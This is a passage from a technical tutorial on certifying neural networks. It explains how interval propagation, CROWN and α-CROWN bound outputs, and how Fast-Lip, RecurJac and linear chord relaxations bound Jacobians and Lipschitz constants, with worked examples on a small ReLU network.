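2a − 2b + 0.5 ≥ 2x − 2(0.75x + 0.75) + 0.5 = 0.5x − 1.

For x between −1 and 1, the first expression is at most 1.5 and the second is at least −1.5, so the third neuron's limits are [−1.5, 1.5]. For the fourth neuron, the same substitution gives 0.5x + 2 ≤ −a + b + 2 ≤ −0.25x + 2.75, so the limits are [1.5, 3]. Both ranges are 40% narrower than the intervals, but they determine the same slopes, because the third neuron is still unstable and the fourth is still always active. For x from 0.1 to 0.9, the lines are exact and the third neuron's limits are both −0.5, so its slope is 0.

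In a deeper network, we repeat the substitution layer by layer. Suppose A h_i + c is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, where A is a row of coefficients and c a number. Write the upper lines of layer i as S_U z_i + t_U and the lower lines as S_L z_i + t_L, where S_U and S_L are diagonal matrices of slopes. Replacing h_i with these lines and z_i with W_i h_(i-1) + b_i gives a new bound A′ h_(i-1) + c′, with

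A′ = (A⁺ S_U + A⁻ S_L) W_i

c′ = c + A⁺ (S_U b_i + t_U) + A⁻ (S_L b_i + t_L).

As before, A⁺ and A⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of A. At the first layer, the bound becomes A x + c, which depends only on the input. If the input box runs from x_L to x_U, each input can be set to its worst value separately, so the largest possible value is

A⁺ x_U + A⁻ x_L + c.

For a box that extends a distance ε from its centre x_0 in every coordinate, the maximum of A x + c is A x_0 + ε(|A_1| + |A_2| + ...) + c. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x_0, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum.

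Working backwards helps because terms can cancel before any line replaces them. The output of the example network is relu(2a − 2b + 0.5) + (−a + b + 2), since the fourth neuron is always active. With the limits [−1.5, 1.5], the upper line for the remaining ReLU has slope 0.5 and intercept 0.75, so

f(x) ≤ 0.5(2a − 2b + 0.5) + 0.75 − a + b + 2 = 3.

Both a and b drop out, and their own relaxations no longer matter. Intervals give an upper limit of 6.

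The substitution can also run forwards, bounding each neuron by linear functions of the input as soon as its layer is reached. The lines are then chosen before the coefficients that a later layer will apply to them are known. Xu and colleagues worked through a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Intervals limited its output to [−56, 32], forward propagation to [−56, 24.3] and backward propagation to [−42, 24.3], even though both passes used the same lines.

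### Choosing the lower slopes

CROWN's rule for α minimises an area at each neuron, which is not the same as making the final bound tight. In the example network, leaving the lower slope of b open gives the third neuron's upper bound as

(1 − 2α)x + 1.5 − α.

For x between −1 and 1, the largest value of the expression is 1.5 when α = 1, 2.5 when α = 0, and 1 when α = 0.5, which removes the x term. The best lower limit is −1, with a slope of 0.75 for a. Setting both slopes to 0 gives exactly the interval limits in this network.

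Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust the slopes by gradient descent and stop at any time. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a fast procedure for doing this, now known as α-CROWN. According to *Beta-CROWN* (2021), CROWN without this procedure computes bounds quickly, but they are loose, and more running time does not tighten them.

| Method | 2a − 2b + 0.5 | −a + b + 2 | f(x) |
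|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2.5, 2.5] | [1, 3.5] | [1, 6] |
| CROWN, lower slopes of 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [1.5, 3] | [1.5, 3] |
| Optimised lower slopes | [−1, 1] | [1.75, 2.75] | [2.25, 2.75] |
| True range | [−0.5, 0.5] | [2, 2.5] | [2.25, 2.5] |

The optimised limits for the third neuron are the tightest that the triangles allow. At x = −0.5, the triangles allow a = 0.25 together with b = 0, which gives a pre-activation of 1. The true value of a there is 0, but a relaxation that treats each neuron separately can't use that fact. Some methods get tighter limits by relaxing several neurons jointly, which takes more computation.

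The slopes can also affect one another. Tighter limits on a hidden neuron narrow its triangle, which improves every bound that passes through it. In the table, the upper limit on f falls from 3 to 2.75 only because the third neuron's limits shrink from [−1.5, 1.5] to [−1, 1]. Implementations of α-CROWN therefore optimise the slopes used for hidden neurons together with those used for the output. They usually keep separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, because the best values can differ.

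### What the bounds cost

Interval propagation computes two numbers per neuron where an ordinary forward pass computes one, so it takes a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass. A backward substitution from a single neuron also takes a small multiple, about as much as computing a gradient. The lines for each layer depend on that layer's pre-activation limits, so full CROWN runs a substitution for every neuron, beginning with the earliest layers. For N neurons, this takes roughly as much computation as N forward passes. In a network with m layers of n neurons, the total is order m²n³ operations, compared with order mn² for one forward pass. Zhang, Weng and colleagues could still certify a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

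A faster hybrid computes the hidden neurons' limits with interval arithmetic and runs the backward substitution only from the outputs. Its running time grows with the number of outputs, which is usually far smaller than the number of neurons. In the example network, the hybrid gives [1.5, 3.5] for the output, compared with [1.5, 3] for full CROWN.

Substituting only for the neurons that intervals leave unstable also saves computation, and loses less precision. A stable neuron's lines are exact no matter how loose its limits are, so it doesn't need its own substitution. In the example, this skips the fourth neuron. Optimising the slopes adds computation, because every gradient step repeats the backward passes.

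### Tools

The most widely used implementation is auto_LiRPA, the library that Xu and colleagues released with their paper. It treats a network as a graph of simple operations, such as multiplications and ReLUs, and applies a bounding rule to each one, just as automatic differentiation applies derivative rules. Users can therefore bound a new architecture without deriving anything by hand. The graph can also include operations beyond the network itself, such as the chain-rule computation of its derivatives.

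The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this library. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use it on control systems. The user writes the function in PyTorch, states the limits on its inputs and requests bounds on its outputs. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN either prove that a property holds or are inconclusive. When α-CROWN's bounds are not tight enough, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

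Both tools are written in Python, which makes them awkward to embed in other software. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ implementation of intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for neural network verifiers, giving each tool 20 optimisation steps. On CPUs, Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five sets, equally wide on four and very slightly wider on two. Luna was faster on all 11, and on a GPU it typically took a third to a half of auto_LiRPA's time. However, it covers fewer operations. It supported only 11 of the competition's 16 regular sets, and it can't yet optimise slopes for the sigmoid.

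The derivations above assume exact arithmetic, but these tools round every number. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only up to rounding error. For a Jacobian bound, this matters most when a pre-activation limit is very close to zero, because a tiny error can then make the tool treat a slope as fixed when it could still vary. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem with a framework that defines a network inside the proof assistant Lean and checks interval and CROWN-style bounds against that definition. The framework represents rounded arithmetic explicitly, but Lean has not verified the fast graphics-processor code.

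## Interval bounds on the Jacobian: Fast-Lip and RecurJac

The weights in the chain rule are constants, so bounds on the slopes are enough to bound the Jacobian. The simplest methods compute a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the Jacobian, working back from the output one layer at a time.

### Slope ranges

A neuron's pre-activation limits l and u determine how far its slope can vary:

| Activation function | l and u both negative | l negative, u positive | l and u both positive |
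|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid-shaped function σ | σ′(l) to σ′(u) | σ′(max(−l, u)) to σ′(0) | σ′(u) to σ′(l) |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, here 0.3, instead of replacing them with zero. The sigmoid-shaped functions include the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent. Their slope σ′ is largest at zero and falls off equally on both sides, so on any interval it is highest at the point nearest to zero and lowest at the point farthest from it. For the hyperbolic tangent, the slope ranges from 0.07 to 1 for pre-activations between −1 and 2, and from 0.07 to 0.42 for those between 1 and 2. Unlike a ReLU neuron that is always active, which has a single slope, a hyperbolic tangent neuron has a range of slopes on every interval.

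The lowest and highest slopes of neuron r are m_r and M_r. The formulas below assume that m_r is never negative. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption for RecurJac, and their list of functions that satisfy it includes those in the table. GELU violates it because its slope falls to about −0.13 for some negative inputs.

### The last two weight matrices

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip, an algorithm that carries intervals through the chain rule. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Fast-Lip computes the same kind of bound as Certify, an earlier method that only handled networks with one hidden layer.

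The derivative of the output with respect to the last hidden layer is W_n, which contains no slopes. One layer further back, J_(n-1) = W_n D_(n-1) W_(n-1), and the entry in row j and column k is

(J_(n-1))_jk = Σ_r (W_n)_jr s_r (W_(n-1))_rk,

where s_r is the slope of neuron r. Each slope appears in only one term of the sum, multiplied by the known number (W_n)_jr (W_(n-1))_rk. To get the upper limit, we set s_r to M_r where this number is positive and to m_r where it is negative. For the lower limit, we do the opposite. If every slope can take any value in its range independently of the others, these limits are exact.

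In the example network, J_2 = (2 s_c − s_d, −2 s_c + s_d). For x between −1 and 1, even interval propagation shows that s_d = 1, while s_c can be 0 or 1. The entries are therefore 2 s_c − 1 and 1 − 2 s_c, which both lie in [−1, 1].

The limits are exact for each entry but not for the matrix. The first entry reaches 1 when s_c = 1 and the second when s_c = 0, so the row (1, 1) satisfies both limits but never occurs. A method that bounds the entries separately therefore can't always find the largest norm, even with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding the largest sum of absolute values in the gradient of such a network is equivalent to Max-Cut, an NP-complete problem.

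### Why the errors grow

For earlier layers, J_(i) = J_(i+1) D_i W_i, and J_(i+1) is no longer constant, so Fast-Lip uses the interval computed for each of its entries in the previous step. If an entry lies in [L, U], its product with the corresponding neuron's slope also lies in [L, U] when the neuron is always active, is 0 when the neuron is always inactive, and lies between min(L, 0) and max(U, 0) when the neuron is unstable. Fast-Lip then multiplies these intervals by the entries of W_i and adds them up, using the same rule for positive and negative weights as interval propagation.

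Let e_1 and e_2 be the two entries of J_2 in the example network. The full derivative is

J_1 = e_1 s_a + e_2 s_b.

Both neurons in the first layer are unstable, so each product lies in [−1, 1] and the sum lies in [−2, 2]. Fast-Lip therefore returns a bound of 2, while the product bound is 8 and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The intervals do not capture the fact that e_1 and e_2 always sum to zero. Because they do, J_1 = e_1(s_a − s_b), which lies between −1 and 1 even if s_a and s_b vary freely. J_1 could reach the bound of 2 only if e_1 and e_2 were both 1, which would require s_c to be 1 in one term and 0 in the other.

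In a deeper network, this happens at every layer. If all the neurons in a layer are active, the width of the interval for entry k of J_i is

Σ_r |(W_i)_rk| × (width of the interval for entry r of J_(i+1)).

The formula contains the absolute values of the weights, so uncertainties that would cancel in the real network add up instead. Unstable neurons can widen the intervals further by extending them to zero.

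Weng and colleagues' experiments show the effect of depth. For each of 100 test images, they used Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin to compute a distance within which no change to the image could switch the network's answer to a randomly chosen other class. Fast-Lin, the forerunner of CROWN, bounds the output directly. Fast-Lip took its pre-activation limits from Fast-Lin, so the difference in their results comes from the final step. The table gives the average distances in the maximum norm for classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR). The number of layers is the number of weight matrices.

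| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 81% |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 56% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 32% |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 18% |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 8% |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 6% |

Fast-Lip did better on the two-layer network when Weng and colleagues measured the change to an image as the sum of the absolute changes to its pixels. It guaranteed a distance of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a much slower method based on linear programming. For this distance, the Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest entry of the gradient, and with two layers Fast-Lip's bounds on each entry are exact. With three layers, Fast-Lip again guaranteed a smaller distance than Fast-Lin, 2.26 compared with 2.60.

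### How RecurJac uses known signs

RecurJac (Zhang et al., AAAI 2019) avoids some of these intervals because choosing a neuron's worst slope often requires only the sign of the later derivative.

Take a network with one output, so that each J_i is a single row. (If there are several outputs, RecurJac treats each row separately.) Entry k of J_i is

Σ_r (J_(i+1))_r s_r w_r, where w_r = (W_i)_rk.

RecurJac has already computed lower and upper bounds L_r and U_r for each (J_(i+1))_r. It divides the sum into terms where the sign of (J_(i+1))_r is known, because L_r ≥ 0 or U_r ≤ 0, and terms where the sign is unknown, because L_r < 0 < U_r.

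When the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses plain intervals. The largest value of the term is M_r U_r w_r if w_r is positive and M_r L_r w_r if w_r is negative. Swapping L_r and U_r gives the smallest value. The highest slope M_r appears in every case because it moves both ends of the interval away from zero.

Suppose that (J_(i+1))_r is never negative and we want an upper bound. If w_r is positive, the term is largest at the highest slope, so we set s_r = M_r. If w_r is negative, we set s_r = m_r. When (J_(i+1))_r is never positive, the two choices are reversed. In each case we replace the slope with a constant, t_r.

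Fast-Lip would now insert the interval for (J_(i+1))_r. RecurJac instead expands it with the chain rule, J_(i+1) = J_(i+2) D_(i+1) W_(i+1). The terms with known signs then add up to

J_(i+2) D_(i+1) v, where v = Σ_r t_r w_r × (column r of W_(i+1)).

The column v consists of known numbers and replaces a column of W_(i+1), so the problem now has the form of a Jacobian bound for a network with one fewer layer. Positive and negative contributions can cancel inside v before any interval enters the calculation.

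RecurJac then applies the same procedure to this shallower network. It checks the signs of the entries of J_(i+2), uses intervals for those whose sign is unknown, and merges the next layer into v for the rest. The recursion ends at the last two weight matrices, where the exact formula applies. Adding the interval terms from each level gives the upper bound for the entry. The lower bound uses the opposite slopes, so it needs its own column v.

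A change to the example network shows the benefit. Multiply the second ReLU in the output by 3:

g(x) = relu(2a − 2b + 0.5) + 3 relu(−a + b + 2).

For x from 0.1 to 0.9, both neurons in the first layer are active. With pre-activation limits from interval propagation, the third neuron stays unstable and the fourth is active, so J_2 = (2 s_c − 3, 3 − 2 s_c). Its entries lie in [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. Fast-Lip adds these intervals and gets [−2, 2]. RecurJac sees that both signs are known and merges the first two weight matrices:

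v = (2, −1) + (−2, 1) = (0, 0).

The derivative is therefore exactly 0, which is correct, since g is constant on this region.

In the original network, the same region and pre-activation limits give J_2 = (2 s_c − 1, 1 − 2 s_c), whose entries have unknown signs, so RecurJac uses intervals and returns 2. Merging the layers would again give 0, because both first-layer slopes are fixed at 1. Shi and colleagues point out this weakness: except in the exact step for the last two weight matrices, RecurJac uses intervals for every entry of unknown sign, even if the neuron's slope is certain. They also show that RecurJac is a special case of linear bound propagation with looser relaxations.

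Better pre-activation limits solve the problem on this small region. CROWN shows that the third neuron is inactive there, so J_2 = (−1, 1) and RecurJac returns 0. But on the interval from −1 to 1, the third neuron switches on and off, so both entries of J_2 have unknown signs no matter how good the limits are, and RecurJac returns 2, the same as Fast-Lip.

### The maximum norm

Adding up the largest absolute values of the entries in each row of J_1 gives a bound in the maximum norm, but the bound is loose if the entries cannot all reach those values simultaneously.

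RecurJac improves on this with the same use of signs. If an entry is never negative, its absolute value is the entry itself, and if it is never positive, its absolute value is minus the entry. The absolute values of all the entries with known signs therefore add up to

The expression is J_2 D_1 v, where v is the sum of the columns of W_1 for the positive entries minus the sum of the columns for the negative entries.

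This is a single derivative, and RecurJac computes an upper limit for it by running the recursion again. Each entry with an unknown sign still contributes its largest absolute value. The bound is the largest of the resulting row totals.

The larger of x₁ and x₂ has Jacobian (s, 1 − s), and bounding the entries separately gave a bound of 2. If x₂ is always positive, a network can compute this function as relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂). Neither entry of the Jacobian is ever negative, so RecurJac bounds their sum, s + (1 − s), and gets the correct value of 1.

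If x₂ can also be negative, the network needs a third ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂).

Zhang and colleagues use this formula to extend RecurJac to max-pooling, and they handle larger groups of values by combining them in pairs. However, the calculation lets the slopes of relu(x₂) and relu(−x₂) vary independently. This widens the limits for the second entry to [−1, 2] and raises the norm bound to 3, although the Lipschitz constant of the maximum is still 1.

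### Comparisons on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac on three MNIST networks and one CIFAR network:

- a 10-layer leaky ReLU network for MNIST, with 20 neurons per hidden layer
- a 5-layer hyperbolic tangent network for MNIST, with 50 neurons per hidden layer
- a 7-layer ReLU network for MNIST, with hidden layers shrinking from 1,024 to 32 neurons
- a 10-layer ReLU network for CIFAR, with hidden layers shrinking from 2,048 to 128 neurons.

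The RecurJac paper bounds the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm on boxes around one random image from each data set, with radii from 0.001 to 1. It compares the results with the product bound and, except for the hyperbolic tangent network, with Fast-Lip.

When the radius was small, RecurJac's bounds were much smaller than Fast-Lip's, by up to two orders of magnitude on the 10-layer MNIST network. As the radius grew, RecurJac's bound increased and then levelled off at a value that holds for all inputs. This global bound was still orders of magnitude below the product bound.

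The example network behaves in a similar way. Let x run from −R to R, with pre-activation limits from interval propagation. The true Lipschitz constant is 1 for every positive R, but the bound depends on which neurons are unstable:

| R | Entries of J_2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.125 | −1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 to 2 | [−1, 1] and [−1, 1] | 2 |
| above 2 | [−1, 2] and [−2, 1] | 3 |

When R is above 2, the limits leave all four neurons unstable. Each slope can then be anything from 0 to 1, so a larger region can't loosen the bound further, and 3 is a global bound.

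In these experiments, RecurJac gave tighter bounds than Fast-Lip on the chosen images. Zhang and colleagues did not compute exact Lipschitz constants for these networks, so the experiments do not show how close the bounds are to the exact values. Later comparisons include exact values for small networks. The bounds for the large networks were high in absolute terms. In the CIFAR plot, the vertical axis runs from about 10⁴ to 10¹², and a Lipschitz bound of 10⁴ allows the outputs to change by 10 when every pixel value changes by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues also used RecurJac to guarantee that small changes do not alter a classifier's answer, and to find regions without stationary points.

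### Backward and forward versions

The backward version above bounds the derivatives of the output with respect to earlier and earlier layers. A forward version starts at the input and bounds the derivatives of later and later layers with respect to it, by applying the same algorithm to the transposed product of matrices.

The direction of the calculation affects the bound. In the example network, the forward calculation begins with the derivatives of the second layer's pre-activations, 2 s_a − 2 s_b and −s_a + s_b. Their limits are [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], so the final bound is 3 instead of 2. On the larger networks, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the forward version usually gave slightly tighter bounds. They had expected this at least for the early layers, because pre-activation limits are tightest near the input and the forward version uses those limits first.

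The forward version is much slower for image classifiers because it runs the algorithm once for each input, while the backward version runs it once for each output. A CIFAR classifier has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs. Weng and colleagues likewise recommend running Fast-Lip from the output, since its intermediate matrices then have one row per output instead of one column per input.

The recursion itself adds less computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, RecurJac takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip on a network with H layers. On the CIFAR network, using one processor core, a single Lipschitz bound took 2.4 seconds with the non-recursive method (the paper prints "FastLin", evidently a slip for Fast-Lip) and 10.5 seconds with backward RecurJac. The forward version took an hour, and a variant that starts after the first layer to save memory took five hours. Zhang and colleagues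 therefore prefer the backward version for networks with far fewer outputs than inputs.

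## Linear bounds on the Jacobian

Fast-Lip and RecurJac both return an upper bound of 2 for the example network, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Their bound is loose because they replace e_1 and e_2, the two entries of J_2, with separate intervals, which loses the fact that the entries always sum to zero. CROWN avoids this kind of loss for pre-activations by keeping a linear expression in earlier quantities until terms cancel. Shi and colleagues apply the same technique to derivatives.

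### The chain rule as a computation graph

The chain rule is itself a computation in layers. It starts with J_n = W_n and repeats the step

J_i = J_(i+1) D_i W_i

until it reaches J_1. Shi and colleagues attach these steps to the network's own computation and add a final step that takes the norm of J_1. The combined graph has the same input x as the network, and its output is ‖J_1‖∞. They call the original part the forward graph and the added part the backward graph. The two parts are connected only through the slopes, because D_i depends on the pre-activations z_i.

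Software can build the backward graph automatically. Li and colleagues describe a program that starts at the network's output, works backward through the operations and attaches to each one a node that computes its derivative. This works for convolutions and skip connections as well as plain layers.

Bounding the norm then takes three rounds of linear propagation. In the first, CROWN finds limits l_i and u_i on every pre-activation, which determine which slopes are fixed. The second finds limits L_i and U_i on every entry of J_i, starting with J_(n-1) and ending with J_1. The third bounds the norm. Each substitution starts at the quantity being bounded and moves through J_1, J_2 and so on to J_n. Since J_n is the constant matrix W_n, the result is a number, and the input region affects it only through the slopes.

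Most of the computation happens in the middle round. In a network with 10 outputs and 1,000 neurons in a layer, J_i has 10,000 entries for that layer, and each needs a lower and an upper bound.

Multiplying by a weight matrix is already linear, so only the absolute values in the norm and the product of a derivative with an uncertain slope need a relaxation.

### A line above the absolute value

The maximum norm of J_1 is its largest row sum of absolute values, so we can bound each row separately and keep the largest result. Let t be one entry of a row, with limits L and U. The absolute value is a convex function, so between L and U its graph lies below its chord, the straight line that joins the end points:

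|t| ≤ |L| + (|U| − |L|)(t − L)/(U − L).

If t is never negative, the right-hand side is simply t, and if t is never positive, it is −t. If L < 0 < U, it becomes

|t| ≤ ((U + L)t − 2LU)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 2, the line is (t + 4)/3. It meets the absolute value at both ends of the interval and is furthest from it at t = 0, where the line equals 4/3. We don't need a line below the absolute value, because we only want an upper bound on the norm.

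Adding the lines for all entries of the row gives J_1 v + c, where the column vector v holds the slopes of the lines and c is a constant. Since J_1 = J_2 D_1 W_1, the next step uses J_2 D_1 (W_1 v), and weights of opposite sign can cancel inside W_1 v.

We can try this on the three-ReLU formula for the larger of two numbers, for which RecurJac returned 3:

max(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂).

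If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the slopes, the Jacobian is (s₁, −s₁ + s₂ + s₃), and its entries lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 2]. With the chords, the norm is at most

s₁ + (−s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 4)/3 = (2s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 4)/3,

which is at most 8/3. The true constant is 1, so the bound is too high by 5/3. The chord adds 2/3 of this, because the norm itself never exceeds 2 for any slopes between 0 and 1. The remaining 1 comes from treating the slopes of relu(x₂) and relu(−x₂) as independent.

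### A derivative times an unknown slope

Now let t be an entry of J_(i+1), again with limits L and U, and let s be the slope of the neuron it belongs to. If the neuron is stable, the product ts is either t or 0, and no relaxation is necessary. If the neuron is unstable, s can be anything from 0 to 1, so ts can be anything between 0 and t. For positive t the largest product is t and the smallest is 0; for negative t it is the other way round. We can write both cases with ReLUs:

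−relu(−t) ≤ ts ≤ relu(t).

The ReLUs here act on derivatives and have nothing to do with the network's own activations. When t has a known sign, both limits are already linear: 0 ≤ ts ≤ t if t is never negative, and t ≤ ts ≤ 0 if it is never positive. When L < 0 < U, we replace each limit with its chord. The upper limit is 0 at t = L and U at t = U, and the lower limit is L at t = L and 0 at t = U, so

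L(U − t)/(U − L) ≤ ts ≤ U(t − L)/(U − L).

CROWN also uses a chord above each unstable ReLU, but it has to choose the slope α of the line below. There is no slope to choose here, because relu(t) is convex and only needs a line above it, while −relu(−t) is concave and only needs a line below it.

In the example network, for x from −1 to 1, the derivative is

J_1 = e_1 s_a + e_2 s_b, with e_1 = 2 s_c − 1 and e_2 = 1 − 2 s_c.

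The entries e_1 and e_2 lie in [−1, 1] and both first-layer neurons are unstable. The upper chords are (e_1 + 1)/2 and (e_2 + 1)/2, which gives

J_1 ≤ (e_1 + e_2)/2 + 1 = 1.

The lower chords are (e_1 − 1)/2 and (e_2 − 1)/2, which give J_1 ≥ −1 in the same way. Since J_1 lies between −1 and 1, the chord above |J_1| is the constant 1. The bound is therefore 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

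Each chord on its own is still loose. The chord for e_1 allows e_1 s_a to be as large as 1, as the interval does, but only when e_1 is 1. Then e_2 is −1, and the chord for e_2 gives an upper bound of 0.

Larger regions make more neurons unstable. For x from −R to R, with pre-activation limits from interval propagation, the bounds are:

| R | RecurJac | Chords | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
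| 0.125 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| above 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row all four slopes are free, so e_1 lies in [−1, 2] and e_2 in [−2, 1]. The upper chords are 2(e_1 + 1)/3 and (e_2 + 2)/3. Because e_2 = −e_1, the chords sum to (e_1 + 4)/3, which is at most 2. No smaller bound holds for four free slopes, because J_1 = (s_a − s_b)(2 s_c − s_d) equals 2 when s_a = s_c = 1 and s_b = s_d = 0. Only tighter pre-activation limits or smaller regions can improve the bound.

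### Why no other lines are tighter

Shi and colleagues prove that the chords are the tightest linear bounds for a single unstable neuron. At every t between L and U, any other valid upper line lies strictly above the upper chord, and any other valid lower line lies strictly below the lower chord.

Their proof works through several cases, but there is a shorter argument for L < 0 < U. The product ts is 0 when t = L and s = 0, and it is U when t = U and s = 1. A valid upper line must therefore be at least 0 at t = L and at least U at t = U. The chord through (L, 0) and (U, U) has exactly these values, so any other valid upper line is higher at one or both ends, and therefore everywhere in between. The same argument works for the lower line with the points (L, L) and (U, 0).

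The theorem applies to one neuron at a time, with L, U and the slope range given. It does not account for relations between neurons, so the bound for relu(x) − relu(−x) is still 2 on any region around zero.

The theorem also treats the slope as independent of the input, and so of the derivative it multiplies. In the example network, the first neuron is active only for positive x, where e_1 is −1, so the product e_1 s_a is never positive. A relaxation that used this could lower the neuron's upper line to zero, below the chord that is optimal according to the theorem. The limits L and U can add further error, because they come from earlier rounds of the same procedure and may themselves be loose.

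### RecurJac as a special case

Zhang and colleagues derived RecurJac without reference to linear bound propagation. Shi and colleagues show that it performs the same propagation with different lines.

Where the sign of t is known, the lines are the same as RecurJac's. Suppose t is never negative and the product ts is multiplied by a weight w. For an upper bound on tsw, we use ts ≤ t if w is positive and ts ≥ 0 if w is negative. This is the same as setting the slope s to 1 or 0, as RecurJac does. The expression still contains t, so we can merge the next layer's weights with it, which gives RecurJac's column v.

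Where the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses

L ≤ ts ≤ U.

These are horizontal lines that no longer contain t, so no later term can cancel against it. In the example network, they give e_1 s_a ≤ 1 and e_2 s_b ≤ 1, which leads to the bound of 2. For the absolute value, RecurJac uses another horizontal line, at the larger of |L| and |U|. The region between the horizontal lines around ts has area (U − L)², twice that of the region between the chords.

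Shi and colleagues prove the equivalence by working back from the output. Both methods start with J_n = W_n and give the same limits for J_(n-1), because the signs of constant weights are known. If their limits match for all later layers, the lines above make them match for the next layer back too. RecurJac uses its intervals for entries of unknown sign even where the neuron's slope is fixed, so it returned 2 for x from 0.1 to 0.9 with interval limits on the pre-activations. Linear propagation passes e_1 and e_2 through the active neurons unchanged, adds them and gets the correct answer, 0.

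Because only the lines differ, Shi and colleagues could run RecurJac's relaxation in their own program on convolutional networks that the original implementation could not handle. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), Shi and colleagues' method with branch and bound added is nearly as tight as an exact solver and can handle relatively larger models.

### Activations with a range of slopes

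For other activation functions, the slope s lies in some range from m to M. The product then satisfies

min(mt, Mt) ≤ ts ≤ max(mt, Mt).

If m and M are positive, the upper limit is Mt for positive t and mt for negative t. This function has the shape of a leaky ReLU and is still convex, so Shi and colleagues again use its chord, which runs from (L, mL) to (U, MU) when L < 0 < U. The lower line runs from (L, ML) to (U, mU). The short proof of optimality still applies because the product can reach each of these points.

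The larger of two linear functions is convex whatever the signs of m and M, so the chords also work for GELU, whose slope is sometimes negative. RecurJac's formulas exclude negative slopes. The only new requirement is a reliable slope range. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) derives one from GELU's shape. GELU is concave below −√2, convex between −√2 and √2, and concave above √2, so its slope falls, rises and falls again. On any interval, the smallest and largest slopes therefore occur at the ends or at ±√2. For pre-activations from −1 to 2, the slope is −0.08 at −1, 1.09 at 2 and 1.13 at √2, so the range is −0.08 to 1.13.

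### Slopes that depend on the pre-activation

A slope range leaves out how the slope depends on the pre-activation. For a single unstable ReLU, this loses little precision, since the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and no sloping line fits it better than the constants 0 and 1. The slope of a smooth activation changes gradually, so sloping lines can fit it more closely than constants can.

The derivative of the network f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x + 0.1) is the difference of two slopes. For x from 1 to 2, the first neuron's slope ranges from 0.07 to 0.42 and the second's from 0.06 to 0.36, so these ranges bound the derivative between −0.29 and 0.36. The chords for the product ts do not tighten these bounds, because the derivatives that multiply the slopes are the constants 1 and −1.

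On this interval, the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is a convex function. Its chord lies above it, and a parallel line that touches the curve lies below it. Rounded to three decimals, the lines are

−0.349x + 0.704 ≤ slope of the first neuron ≤ −0.349x + 0.769

−0.301x + 0.601 ≤ slope of the second neuron ≤ −0.301x + 0.660.

Subtracting them gives

−0.048x + 0.044 ≤ f′(x) ≤ −0.048x + 0.168,

so the derivative lies between −0.05 and 0.12. The true range is 0.01 to 0.06. The upper limit on the absolute value has fallen from 0.36 to 0.12, because most of the x terms cancel.

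The lines must be chosen with care because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent, plotted against the pre-activation, is a bell-shaped curve, concave near zero and convex beyond about ±0.66. The sigmoid's slope has the same shape but becomes convex beyond about ±1.32. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, derived lines for these curves and added them to α,β-CROWN. Where the curve is concave, they use the chord as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound, and where it is convex, they do the reverse. If the interval contains a change from concave to convex, they find the tangent that passes through one of the curve's end points and use it to decide between a chord and a tangent.

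The verifier could already bound these slopes by combining simpler operations, since the sigmoid's slope is y(1 − y) with y = sigmoid(z). Li, Zhong and colleagues found the resulting bounds too loose, because a general rule for products treats y and 1 − y as independent, although they always sum to 1. For z from −2 to 2, both lie between 0.12 and 0.88. Averaging the two standard upper limits for a product, explained next, gives an upper bound of 0.395 on the sigmoid's slope, which never exceeds 0.25.

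### Products of two varying quantities

In a network with several smooth layers, both factors of ts depend on the input, and we want to keep both dependences. The usual tool is a set of inequalities that Garth McCormick published in 1976. If t lies in [L, U] and s in [m, M], then t − L and M − s are never negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying out (t − L)(M − s) ≥ 0 gives

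ts ≤ Mt + Ls − LM.

The product (U − t)(s − m) gives a second upper limit:

ts ≤ mt + Us − Um.

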